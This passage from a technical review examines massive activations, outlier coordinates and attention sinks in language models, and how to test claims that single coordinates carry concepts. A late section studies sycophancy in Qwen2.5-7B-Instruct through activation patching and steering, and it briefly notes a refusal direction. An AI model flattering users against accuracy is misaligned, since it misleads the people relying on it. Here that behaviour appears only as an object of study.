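The gate lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies the head's output. The softmax is unchanged, so its weights still sum to one, but when the gate is near zero the head outputs almost nothing, whatever those weights are.

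*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) tests several positions for the gate. The review *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) gives the main figures for a 15-billion-parameter model. With a separate gate for each head, the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation fell from about 1,053 to about 94. The gated model also scored higher on RULER, a test of long texts, with 58.8 at 128,000 tokens compared with 31.7 for the ungated model. Large activations are therefore not necessary for good performance in this model.

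When all heads shared one gate, the large activations shrank but the first token still received 30.1% of the attention. The softmax-1 models, by contrast, had large activations but no attention sink.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, gates that depended on the current hidden state almost eliminated massive activations with little effect on perplexity, but fixed gates and gates that depended only on the token's position or embedding did not. This fits the idea that a head needs a way to turn off in some contexts and on in others, which a fixed gate can't provide.

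*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) offers an explanation based on gradients during training. If hundreds of later tokens attend to the first token, its value vector receives gradients from all of them. Earlier work suggests that this concentration of gradients helps massive activations grow. A gate scales down each of those gradients, even if the attention weights stay the same. Gated versions of Pythia-410M and a one-billion-parameter Qwen model had weaker massive activations than the ungated versions.

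### How large the values get in different families

Model families differ in many of these design choices at once, so we should expect their largest activations to differ too. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts and recorded the largest absolute activation in each model. These values ranged from 122 in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B to 696,320 in Google's Gemma3-27B-it. In 22 of the models, the largest value was in the residual stream.

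Larger models usually had larger peaks within a family, but a new generation could reverse the trend completely:

| Size group | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7,968 (1.5B) | 14,208 (1.7B) | 122 (0.8B) |
| Medium | 13,248 (7B) | 17,664 (8B) | 956 (9B) |
| Large | 30,848 (32B) | 35,328 (32B) | about 1,850 (27B) |

(The small and medium Qwen3 values come from one representative layer, so their true peaks could be higher. The last value follows from the ratio that Chen and colleagues give between two Qwen3.5 models.)

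Peaks rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, then fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 100 in the next generation. Such a large drop suggests that good language models do not need huge values. However, the training text, architecture and training method may all have changed between generations, and Chen and colleagues make no claim about the cause. Mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only part of the feed-forward blocks, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size, but this comparison covers only two pairs of models.

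Massive activations can persist even when peaks are smaller. Chen and colleagues count 20 of the 24 models as still having them by Sun's definition, which also requires a value to be 1,000 times the median. That count may be slightly too high. It includes gemma-2-2b, for example, whose listed peak of 2,992 is only 59 times its median of 50.5. The survey measures sizes, not coordinate numbers, so it doesn't show whether two models in a family use the same coordinates.

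### Predicting massive activations from the design

If the architecture causes massive activations, it should be possible to predict them before training. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, tried this with nine Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For each layer, they followed the ratio of the largest activation to the median through training and fitted the curve

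f(t) = A · e^(−λx) · log(x) + K, where x = γt + t₀

Here t is the training step, A sets the height, λ the rate of decay, γ and t₀ the timing, and K the level the curve eventually approaches. The curve explains 98.4% of the variation on average across 188 layers. In middle layers the ratio was usually still rising at the end of training, while in the first and last few layers it peaked early and then fell.

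They then trained standard prediction models to estimate the five numbers from the design alone, using features such as a layer's depth and the number of attention heads relative to the width. On layers held out for testing, the best model explained 85% of the variation in K, 66% in λ, 48% in A, 45% in t₀ and 6% in γ. The design therefore predicts the eventual level much better than the timing.

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues conclude that model design governs massive activations and that these activations are not merely a quirk of the optimizer or the data. Their experiment can't support the second claim. All the Pythia models share the same training recipe and text, so comparing them can't show whether the optimizer or the data affects massive activations.

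The 85% is also less impressive than it sounds. Nine models provide only nine designs, and unless the researchers held out whole models, the training set included neighboring layers from the same models as the test layers. For layers whose ratio was still rising, K is projected rather than measured. The prediction concerns how large a special value becomes, not which coordinate holds it.

### Whether the function only moves

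A good objection to all these experiments is that removing an outlier may only move its function into other coordinates or into the model's parameters. The model would then perform equally well because it would still have that function.

This largely happens with massive activations. In Sun and colleagues' model with learned keys and values, most attention went to those new parameters, even in the first layer. They saw a similar shift in DINOv2, an image model whose developers had added four spare "register" tokens. In the largest version, the massive activations appeared in register 3 instead of the image patches. Its accuracy stayed at 87.0% when all the registers' contents were replaced with their averages, so the registers held constants too. When Kaul and colleagues let the first ten tokens of a text attend to each other freely, the fifth token became the attention sink instead of the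 first.

The reply is therefore right about the function, but it doesn't show that the coordinate carries a concept. If a fixed set of parameters can take over the job, the coordinate can't have done it by carrying information about the text. This is role recurrence, with the role moving out of the residual stream.

Outlier dimensions are a harder case, because OrthoAdam could leave a strong direction in place and merely turn it away from the axes. An identity from He and colleagues shows exactly what kurtosis would miss. Take the vectors of n tokens, each with d entries, and scale them so that the average squared entry is 1. Let x_a be the vector of token a, and let c_i be the list of coordinate i's values over all the tokens. With their definition of kurtosis,

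n²d · kurtosis + Σ_{i≠j} (c_i · c_j)² = Σ_{a,b} (x_a · x_b)²

The right side depends only on how similar the tokens' vectors are, so rotation can't change it. On the left, the kurtosis term measures what stands out in single coordinates, and the other term measures what several coordinates share. If every token has the vector (√2, 0), the kurtosis is 2 and the shared term is zero. Rotating by 45 degrees turns every vector into (1, 1), which lowers the kurtosis to 1 and raises the shared term enough to keep the total the same.

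Low kurtosis can therefore mean that a strong direction has disappeared or that it now lies between the axes. He and colleagues find that design choices that keep tokens' vectors distinct, and so make the right side smaller, also reduce outliers. This suggests that some methods do more than rotate the vectors.

With OrthoAdam, the average largest value at the first token in the 350-million-parameter model fell from 40,196 to 388. If the width is 1,024, as is usual for a model this size, spreading 40,196 evenly over all the coordinates would leave 1,256 in each, so rotation alone can't explain the fall. But the whole stream may also have become smaller, which wouldn't affect the model's computation because normalization divides out the overall size.

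Even if a strong direction survives the change, the data required at most that direction. The training method caused it to be stored in one coordinate. A concept anchor is a claim about the coordinate, so the direction's survival is not enough to support it.

### What a decisive run would measure

The optimizer and attention experiments measure coordinate sizes, attention and loss, but none tests whether a coordinate is a concept anchor. The sign patterns reported by Nalagatla and colleagues suggest that an ordinary-sized coordinate could also carry a concept, which kurtosis would not detect.

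A better experiment would train four models from the same starting weights on the same text in the same order. Two would use Adam and two OrthoAdam, and one model in each pair would have learned keys and values for attention. All four should have a single shared normalization gain, since separate gains can bring outliers back. Kaul's results suggest that 350 million parameters would be enough. Repeating the set with several seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

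At equal loss, the researchers would measure the kurtosis of the first token and the other tokens separately, and the share of variance in the strongest few directions, which rotation doesn't affect. For each concept on a list, such as the language of the text, they would then record how well they can identify it from the best single coordinate, the best coordinate after random rotations of the stream, and the best direction. They would also ablate the best coordinate and the best direction, replacing each with its average, to see whether the model loses that concept and little else.

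If the data cause models to give a concept its own coordinate, the best coordinate should beat the rotated versions in all four models. If the optimizer is responsible, that advantage should disappear under OrthoAdam, while the best direction should work as well as before. An advantage that survived OrthoAdam would be the strongest evidence yet for concept anchors, because the optimizer would not have given the layers a common set of axes.

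## Do the recurring coordinates carry concepts, or constants and word frequency?

A coordinate carries a concept only if its value varies with the concept and the model uses that variation. Researchers often judge special coordinates by how much damage removing them does, which doesn't test for this. If zeroing one coordinate ruins the model and zeroing random ones does not, the model needs that coordinate, but it might need it only as a constant. A value that is the same for every text can't indicate whether a text is in French.

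### Zero and average as replacements

Sun and colleagues found that zeroing four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B cut its average accuracy on five question sets to 36.75%, while setting them to their averages did no harm. Three of the sets offer two answers per question and the other two mostly offer four, so random guessing would score about 40%. The model therefore did no better than guessing after zeroing. LLaMA2-13B has only two massive activations, and the results were similar. Its accuracy was 71.94% normally, 37.50% when they were zeroed and 71.92% when they were set to their averages.

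Zeroing does so much damage partly because of normalization. When one of the first token's entries is 2,622, normalization shrinks its ordinary entries to about 0.005. If we zero the large entry, the ordinary ones come out at about 1, which is 200 times as large. Zeroing one number therefore changes every number the block receives, and the resulting vector is unlike any it received in training.

Zero is therefore not a neutral value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out for ablation in general. Common alternatives are the coordinate's average value, its value on a different input, and the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

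The averages can replace the actual values in LLaMA2-7B because the values hardly vary. Over 100 texts, the largest value averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, and the second largest averaged −1,507.0 with a standard deviation of 83.0. Ordinary entries have a standard deviation of only about 0.5, so this variation is large enough that it could in principle carry information. But both standard deviations are 5.5% of the average's magnitude, which is what we'd expect if the two values grow and shrink together. If they do, little of the variation would reach the next block, because normalization cancels changes in a vector's overall size and these two entries account for nearly all of that size.

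The choice between zero and the average as the replacement value matters less for ordinary units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two replacements for the units most involved in grammatical agreement. In five model families with average activations near zero, including Llama and Mistral, the damage from the two replacements correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Special coordinates are an extreme case, since they are often identified by their huge averages.

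Sun and colleagues overwrote the values only at the tokens where they are massive, so the model still had information about where the spikes were. Coordinate 1415 is huge at the first token and small at most others. Replacing it with its average over all tokens would erase that difference and probably do great damage. For a similar reason, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) uses separate averages for the first token and for later ones. At most, this difference makes 1415 a marker for "first token or first full stop", which concerns position and punctuation, not meaning.

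The model uses the massive activations to form attention sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the first feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in LLaMA3-8B stopped the massive activations from forming, and no attention sink appeared at any layer.

### Large coordinates can have little effect

If size were a good guide to importance, the largest coordinates would also have the most influence on predictions. William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel tested this in *All Bark and No Bite*, using BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They started from cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two vectors u and v are, and split it into one term for each coordinate:

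cos(u, v) = Σ_i u_i v_i / (|u| |v|)

In XLNet's last layer, coordinate 667 has an average of 180.0. The other 767 coordinates average −0.084, with a standard deviation of 0.77. If two vectors both have 180 at coordinate 667 and are unrelated elsewhere, their cosine is about

180² / (180² + 767 × 0.6) = 0.986

By this measure, almost any two words look nearly identical. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dominant coordinate, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variation in the original ones.

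But zeroing the dominant coordinates had almost no effect on the predictions of XLNet and GPT-2. The mismatch between the coordinates' dominance and their effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Removing a large coordinate can leave predictions unchanged if, for example, the coordinate adds the same amount to every word's score, because softmax cancels such a shift.

In the next-to-last layer, each model's most variable coordinate took distinctive values at full stops, at the first position, or both. Subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation removed the dominance of such coordinates. Word similarities then agreed better with human ratings in nearly every layer.

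More recent measurements are less extreme, although they use different statistics. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest coordinate accounts for about 9% of the variance on average, and the largest five for about 19%. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) compares measures of how models represent parts of speech with and without the rescaling, and most of the measures barely change.

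### Common input words in BERT

Outlier dimensions are better candidates for carrying content than massive activations, because they are large for many tokens and their values can vary from token to token. Puccetti and colleagues ran BERT-base on Wikipedia text and correlated the size of coordinates 308 and 381 with how often each input token occurs in text like BERT's training data. The correlations were much higher than those for random coordinates.

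Coordinate 381's correlation with word frequency peaked in the middle layers, where removing the coordinate also did the most damage to BERT. For 308, the correlation was strongest in the early layers, but removal did the most damage near the end of the network. Word frequency is therefore a plausible explanation for the damage from removing 381, but not for the damage from removing 308.

The retraining experiment also suggests that frequency matters, because the BERT-medium run with fewer frequent words developed only mildly damaging outliers. But that model was also worse overall. Its MNLI accuracy was 76.8%, about three points below the first run, so its outliers may have done less damage because it had less accuracy to lose.

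Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a protein model and an audio model, and attribute this to the models' vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. Their image results complicate this explanation, because ViT-base has two outliers despite having no word vocabulary. Removing both lowered its accuracy on a 100-class image test from 92.5% to 84.9%.

### Common output words in newer models

In many newer models, outlier coordinates are linked to the frequency of the *predicted* word. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It gave each model 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words and examined the last-layer vector from which the model predicts the next token. It counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median size was in the top 1% of all values in that layer.

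They zeroed the outliers and, in a separate test, zeroed everything except the outliers. The table gives the percentage of next tokens that each model predicted correctly:

| Model | Outliers | Full model | Outliers zeroed | Only outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 |
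| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1%, and keeping only random coordinates gave less than 0.1% accuracy.

With only its 36 outlier coordinates kept, out of 5,120, Pythia-12B reached 4.7% by guessing common words. It predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. The words "the" and "a" are the right answer 7.5% of the time, so a program that ignored the passage and always guessed "the" would also score a few percent. The full model predicted 7,504 different tokens across the passages, compared with 11,116 when the outliers were zeroed and 195 when only the outliers were kept.

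To score a word, the output head multiplies each coordinate by the word's weight for that coordinate and adds up the products. In Pythia-12B, the outliers together add about 5 to the score of "the", which multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 150, relative to a word that gets no boost. They add about as much when the model correctly predicts "States" instead, but the other 5,084 coordinates raise the score of "States" enough to overcome the boost.

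The outliers thus act much like a constant, although some of their values correlate with how common the predicted word is. Replacing each outlier with its average would show how much of Pythia's 8.7-point loss comes from removing the constant and how much from removing the variation.

This is one of the clearest cases of role recurrence, because Pythia, Mistral, LLaMA3, OLMo2 and Qwen come from five different developers. But all eight models have outliers, and the outliers favour frequent words in only these five. In OPT and Gemma, the outliers' contributions roughly cancel. StableLM loses 19 points without its outliers, but they don't favour any frequent word. Coordinates that count as outliers by the same test can therefore do different things in different models.

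Pythia-12B also predicted frequent words too often before most of its outlier coordinates appeared. At step 500, it had one outlier but already overpredicted "the", "and" and "of". Many more outliers appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000. Of the 38 at step 4,000, only 11 were still outliers at the end of training.

The results for BERT seem to contradict this account, because removing BERT's outliers made it predict *more* frequent words. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in model design and in the definition of outliers may be responsible. Another likely reason is that Puccetti and colleagues disabled the coordinates in every layer, which also stopped attention heads from focusing on separators and punctuation. A model with damaged attention may predict common words because it can't use the context. Zeroing the coordinates only in the last layer leaves attention intact and removes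 the direct boost to common words.

### How coordinate 275 came to store word frequencies

One small model, with 11 layers and GPT-2's width of 768, shows how a coordinate can take on this function. Its output head has no bias, so it can't store how common each word is in a separate constant for that word. The model has to produce these base rates through the residual stream instead.

Before training, each token had an embedding of 768 random numbers. The most extreme number for the token "the" happened to be −3.72, at coordinate 275. Because "the" makes up 3.36% of the training text, this number pulled the coordinate's average over the text down to −0.22, one of the averages farthest from zero among the 768 coordinates.

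Only the output head changed in the first training step. Its weights at coordinate 275 went down for tokens that often follow "the" and up for most others. The weights went down for about 9,000 of the 50,000 tokens, but these included many of the most common ones. A negative value at coordinate 275 now raised the scores of common words, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. In the second step, the feed-forward neurons therefore began to push the coordinate down, and 98% of its values became more negative, which strengthened the pattern in later steps.

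By step 600, a vector entirely along coordinate 275 made the model predict roughly the overall word frequencies. Coordinates 360 and 573 had similar functions for the start of a document and the middle of a word, respectively. A mixture of the three gave a loss of 7.73 against the true word frequencies. A perfect match would give 7.66, and equal probabilities for all words would give 10.8.

In another seed, "the" would probably have its most extreme value at a different coordinate, and we'd expect the same function to develop there. The starting value can explain which coordinate became the main one, but not why the function is concentrated in so few. If the embedding's entries have a typical size of 1, the −3.72 entry accounts for only 1.8% of the vector's squared length. A training method that treated all directions alike would have amplified the whole vector. The concentration on three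 coordinates probably also depends on a training method that favors the coordinate axes, such as Adam.

### A concept or a heuristic?

A coordinate that favours common words does carry a concept in one sense, because word frequency is a real property of language that models learn from text. But an anchor should also reveal something about the particular text the model is processing, and Pythia's outliers favour "the" about equally whether or not it is the right word. Most of the information about frequency is in the output head's weights, which are the same for every text, and the outliers only apply it. Macocco and colleagues aptly call this a heuristic, since the model predicts a common word unless the rest of the vector outweighs the outliers' effect.

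Coordinate 275 could be closer to a concept. A neuron that responds to a specific fact can push the coordinate's value towards zero, which weakens the guess, while a neuron that responds to an ambiguous passage can push it further below zero. The value would then track the model's uncertainty. To test this, researchers could check whether the value predicts how widely the model spreads its probabilities on new text. They could then hold the coordinate at its average value and see whether the model becomes overconfident on ambiguous passages.

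Frequency outliers also show that the first two views don't cover every possibility. They arise partly because the model learns the uneven word frequencies in the text, so they aren't purely a by-product of the training method, but they aren't concept anchors either. Even if the data led every model to develop such a coordinate, its recurrence wouldn't show that it carried a concept.

### Robustness to small changes

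A constant may also help a model in another way. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that very large values protect a network against small changes to its input. A ReLU neuron switches between off and on at a boundary, and an input's distance from that boundary is

|w · x + b| / |w|

Suppose the weights w are (0.6, 0.8) and the bias b is zero. The input (0.2, −0.1) is 0.04 from the boundary, so a small change to it can switch the neuron. If we replace 0.2 with 100, the distance becomes about 60, and a small change can no longer switch the neuron.

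To test the idea, they zeroed the largest values in trained models and then made small changes to the input, chosen to alter the prediction. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, 59.38% of predictions survived these attacks when no values were zeroed, 57.30% when four random values were zeroed, and only 1.95% when the four largest were zeroed. Zeroing the four largest values also reduced accuracy without an attack from 63.48% to 25.98%, while zeroing four random values made almost no difference.

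A large constant would be enough to produce this effect, so the model could depend on the coordinate even if its value never varied with the text. Fahradyan and colleagues also found very large values in an image classifier and in a simple network that recognizes handwritten digits. Neither has attention heads, so attention sinks can't explain these values.

The ablation is weaker evidence for protection than it looks, because a model that has lost more than half its accuracy may be unstable for many reasons. The mathematical argument also leaves out attention and normalization. In GPT and Pythia, the large values occur at every token, so they resemble outlier dimensions more than they resemble LLaMA2-7B's spikes.

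### How much of sycophancy lies along one direction

The finding in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* that one direction accounts for only part of sycophancy comes from a test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model received 64 questions under two instructions, one that encouraged sycophancy and one that discouraged it. Each question had a stored sycophantic answer and a stored normal answer. The researchers measured the model's preference as

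M = average log-probability of the sycophantic answer's tokens − the same average for the normal answer

M was 0.2508 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.1460 under the other, a shift of 0.3968. They then ran the model with the sycophantic instruction again, but replaced part of its layer-20 vector with the matching part from the other run:

| Part replaced | Share of the shift removed |
|---|---|
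| Projection onto the sycophancy direction | 29.73% |
| Everything except that projection | 48.51% |
| Complete vector | 80.80% |

The first row is for a direction, not a single raw coordinate. The rows are separate experiments, so we can't add the first two to get the third. Swapping the whole vector left nearly a fifth of the shift, perhaps because later layers could still attend to the instruction.

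The same direction looks more important in steering experiments. Pushing the model along it throughout the prompt and the answer lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. Steering along a direction can therefore be an effective way to change a behaviour even if the direction doesn't account for most of how the behaviour normally arises.

For refusal, which one direction is nearly enough to capture, restoring the projection recovered 94.2% of the lost signal. These results come from one model, and the sycophancy test measures a preference between stored answers, not what the model would write.

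### Controls for an anchor claim

Suppose researchers claim that coordinate 1200 of some model is an anchor for French. Here are invented results from an ablation test:

| Change to the model | Loss on French text | Loss on English text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Coordinate 1200 set to zero | 3.10 | 3.05 |
| Coordinate 1200 set to its average | 2.40 | 2.01 |
| A matched random coordinate set to its average | 2.01 | 2.01 |

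Zeroing the coordinate does the most damage, but it harms both languages almost equally. Replacing the coordinate with its average harms only French, and this result is the evidence for the claim.

For mean ablation, the average should come from an equal mixture of French and English text. An average over mostly English text would set the coordinate to its usual English value, which would push the model towards English instead of removing the distinction between the two languages.

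Random comparison coordinates should have a similar average and spread to the candidate. Otherwise, any difference could come from size alone. Replacing random units can also do surprising damage. In the study of grammatical agreement, it reduced performance by 5.82% on average, about three quarters of the 7.88% average reduction from replacing the selected units.

The number of units matters too. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes removing random sets of 256 directions, a third of the vector's width, from Pythia-160M. The model's performance fell by about 2% on a parity task but by about 42% on a bracket-matching task.

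**A frequency and position baseline.** In a mostly English training set, French words are rarer than English ones. A coordinate that tracks word frequency would therefore separate the two languages without representing either. Researchers could fit the coordinate's value x for each token as

x = a + b · log(frequency) + c · position + e · French + error

where French is 1 for French text and 0 for English. The claim needs e to be clearly different from zero. Since the first token and full stops can have extreme values, the researchers should leave them out or treat them separately. They could also choose French and English words of equal frequency. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses this kind of design for a copying task, with lowercase tokens in separate frequency bands and the same mix of word lengths in each band.

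*Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) proposes massive activations as "interpretable control knobs", a claim that needs this baseline. It identifies coordinates whose rate of extreme values is over 30 percentage points higher for questions on one subject than on another. Such a coordinate might track the subject, but questions on different subjects also differ in vocabulary, length and punctuation, so the gap alone can't show that it does.

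If a French anchor is selective for French, removing it should harm French much more than Spanish or Italian. If removing it harms all three, the coordinate may represent Romance languages or simply "not English". BERT's outliers fail a broader version of this test, because removing them harms tasks as different as judging film reviews and rating sentence similarity.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A coordinate may carry information even if ablating it does no damage, because other coordinates may hold the same information. In its parity experiments, *Refit the Probe* removed about 140 directions on average from Pythia-160M, training a new probe as it went, before the probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 54%. A similar test for coordinate 1200 would be to remove it and train a new classifier on the remaining coordinates. If the classifier still separated French from English perfectly,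 removing the coordinate would not have removed the concept.

The best of 4,096 coordinates will look promising partly by luck, so the researchers should choose the candidate on one set of texts and test it on another. They should then repeat the whole procedure, with the same selection rule and thresholds, on a model trained from a second seed with different starting weights. The new candidate can be a coordinate other than 1200, but it must pass the same tests.
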